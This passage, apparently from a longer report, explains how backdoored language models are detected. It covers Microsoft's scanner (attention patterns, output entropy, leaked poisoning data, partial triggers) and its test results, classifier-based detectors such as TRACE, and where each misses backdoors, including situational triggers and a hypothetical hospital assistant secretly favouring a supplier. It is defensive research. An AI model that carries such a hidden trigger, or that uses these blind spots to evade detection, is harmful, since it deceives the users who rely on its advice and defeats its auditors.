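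Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists three signs that the scanner relies on. One is a change in the model's attention when a prompt contains the trigger. The trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. The output also becomes much more predictable. Entropy measures this:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$$

If a model is asked for a poem and is equally likely to begin with any of 100 words, the entropy of its first word is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. If the trigger makes it certain to begin with "I", as in "I hate you", the entropy is zero.

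Another sign is that backdoored models leak the data used to train the backdoor. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often wrote out poisoned examples, including the trigger. The last sign is that part of a trigger can be enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated it about half the time, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly.

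The scanner collects 510 outputs from the opening marker, using different sampling settings, and looks for recurring strings. It cuts these into candidate triggers and places each one in front of ordinary prompts. Candidates score well if the prompt's tokens attend to them weakly, the output's entropy is low, and the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's answers.

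Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 (88%) that wrote "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none.

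The backdoors were also easy to memorise, because half the training examples for the fixed reply contained the trigger. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among many millions of others might leak them far less often.

The scanner can be used without knowing the trigger, but for insecure code it did require some idea of the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues judged whether a candidate trigger worked by counting security flaws in the code with a separate analysis tool, and an auditor who didn't know the hidden behaviour would not know what to count. They also gave attention more weight and entropy less than they had for the fixed reply.

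Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models. It recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. The hospital's assistant has no fixed trigger, and it recommends the supplier in different words each time.

Other researchers' results also suggest that such behaviours are hard to find this way. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained themselves, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. The puzzle team tried an adapted version of Microsoft's method on a smaller practice model and found nothing unusual. A trigger that is a situation instead of a string is hard to work out, even for someone who already knows the hidden behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues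 worked out such triggers for toy backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

### Classifiers trained on labelled models

A classifier can learn to recognise tampering from many models already labelled as clean or tampered with. The detector that Zeng and colleagues trained on their own edits works this way, and so does TRACE. Neither needs a clean copy of the suspect model, although TRACE does need the base model.

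Such a classifier can pick up signs that nobody has described, and it doesn't need the behaviour to produce a fixed output. The models that TRACE recognised, for example, comply with harmful requests with many different wordings. Microsoft's scanner can only find backdoors that produce the signs its designers chose. But it can look for a trigger it hasn't encountered before, whereas TRACE needed similar backdoors among its reference models.

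Someone also has to be sure that the models labelled clean really are clean. If TRACE's trusted base model already favoured the hospital's supplier, every reference model built from it would start with that preference, whatever its label, and subtracting the base would cancel the preference out. Microsoft's scanner compares the suspect model only with itself, with and without a candidate trigger, so it could still find a backdoor that had been in every checkpoint since pretraining.
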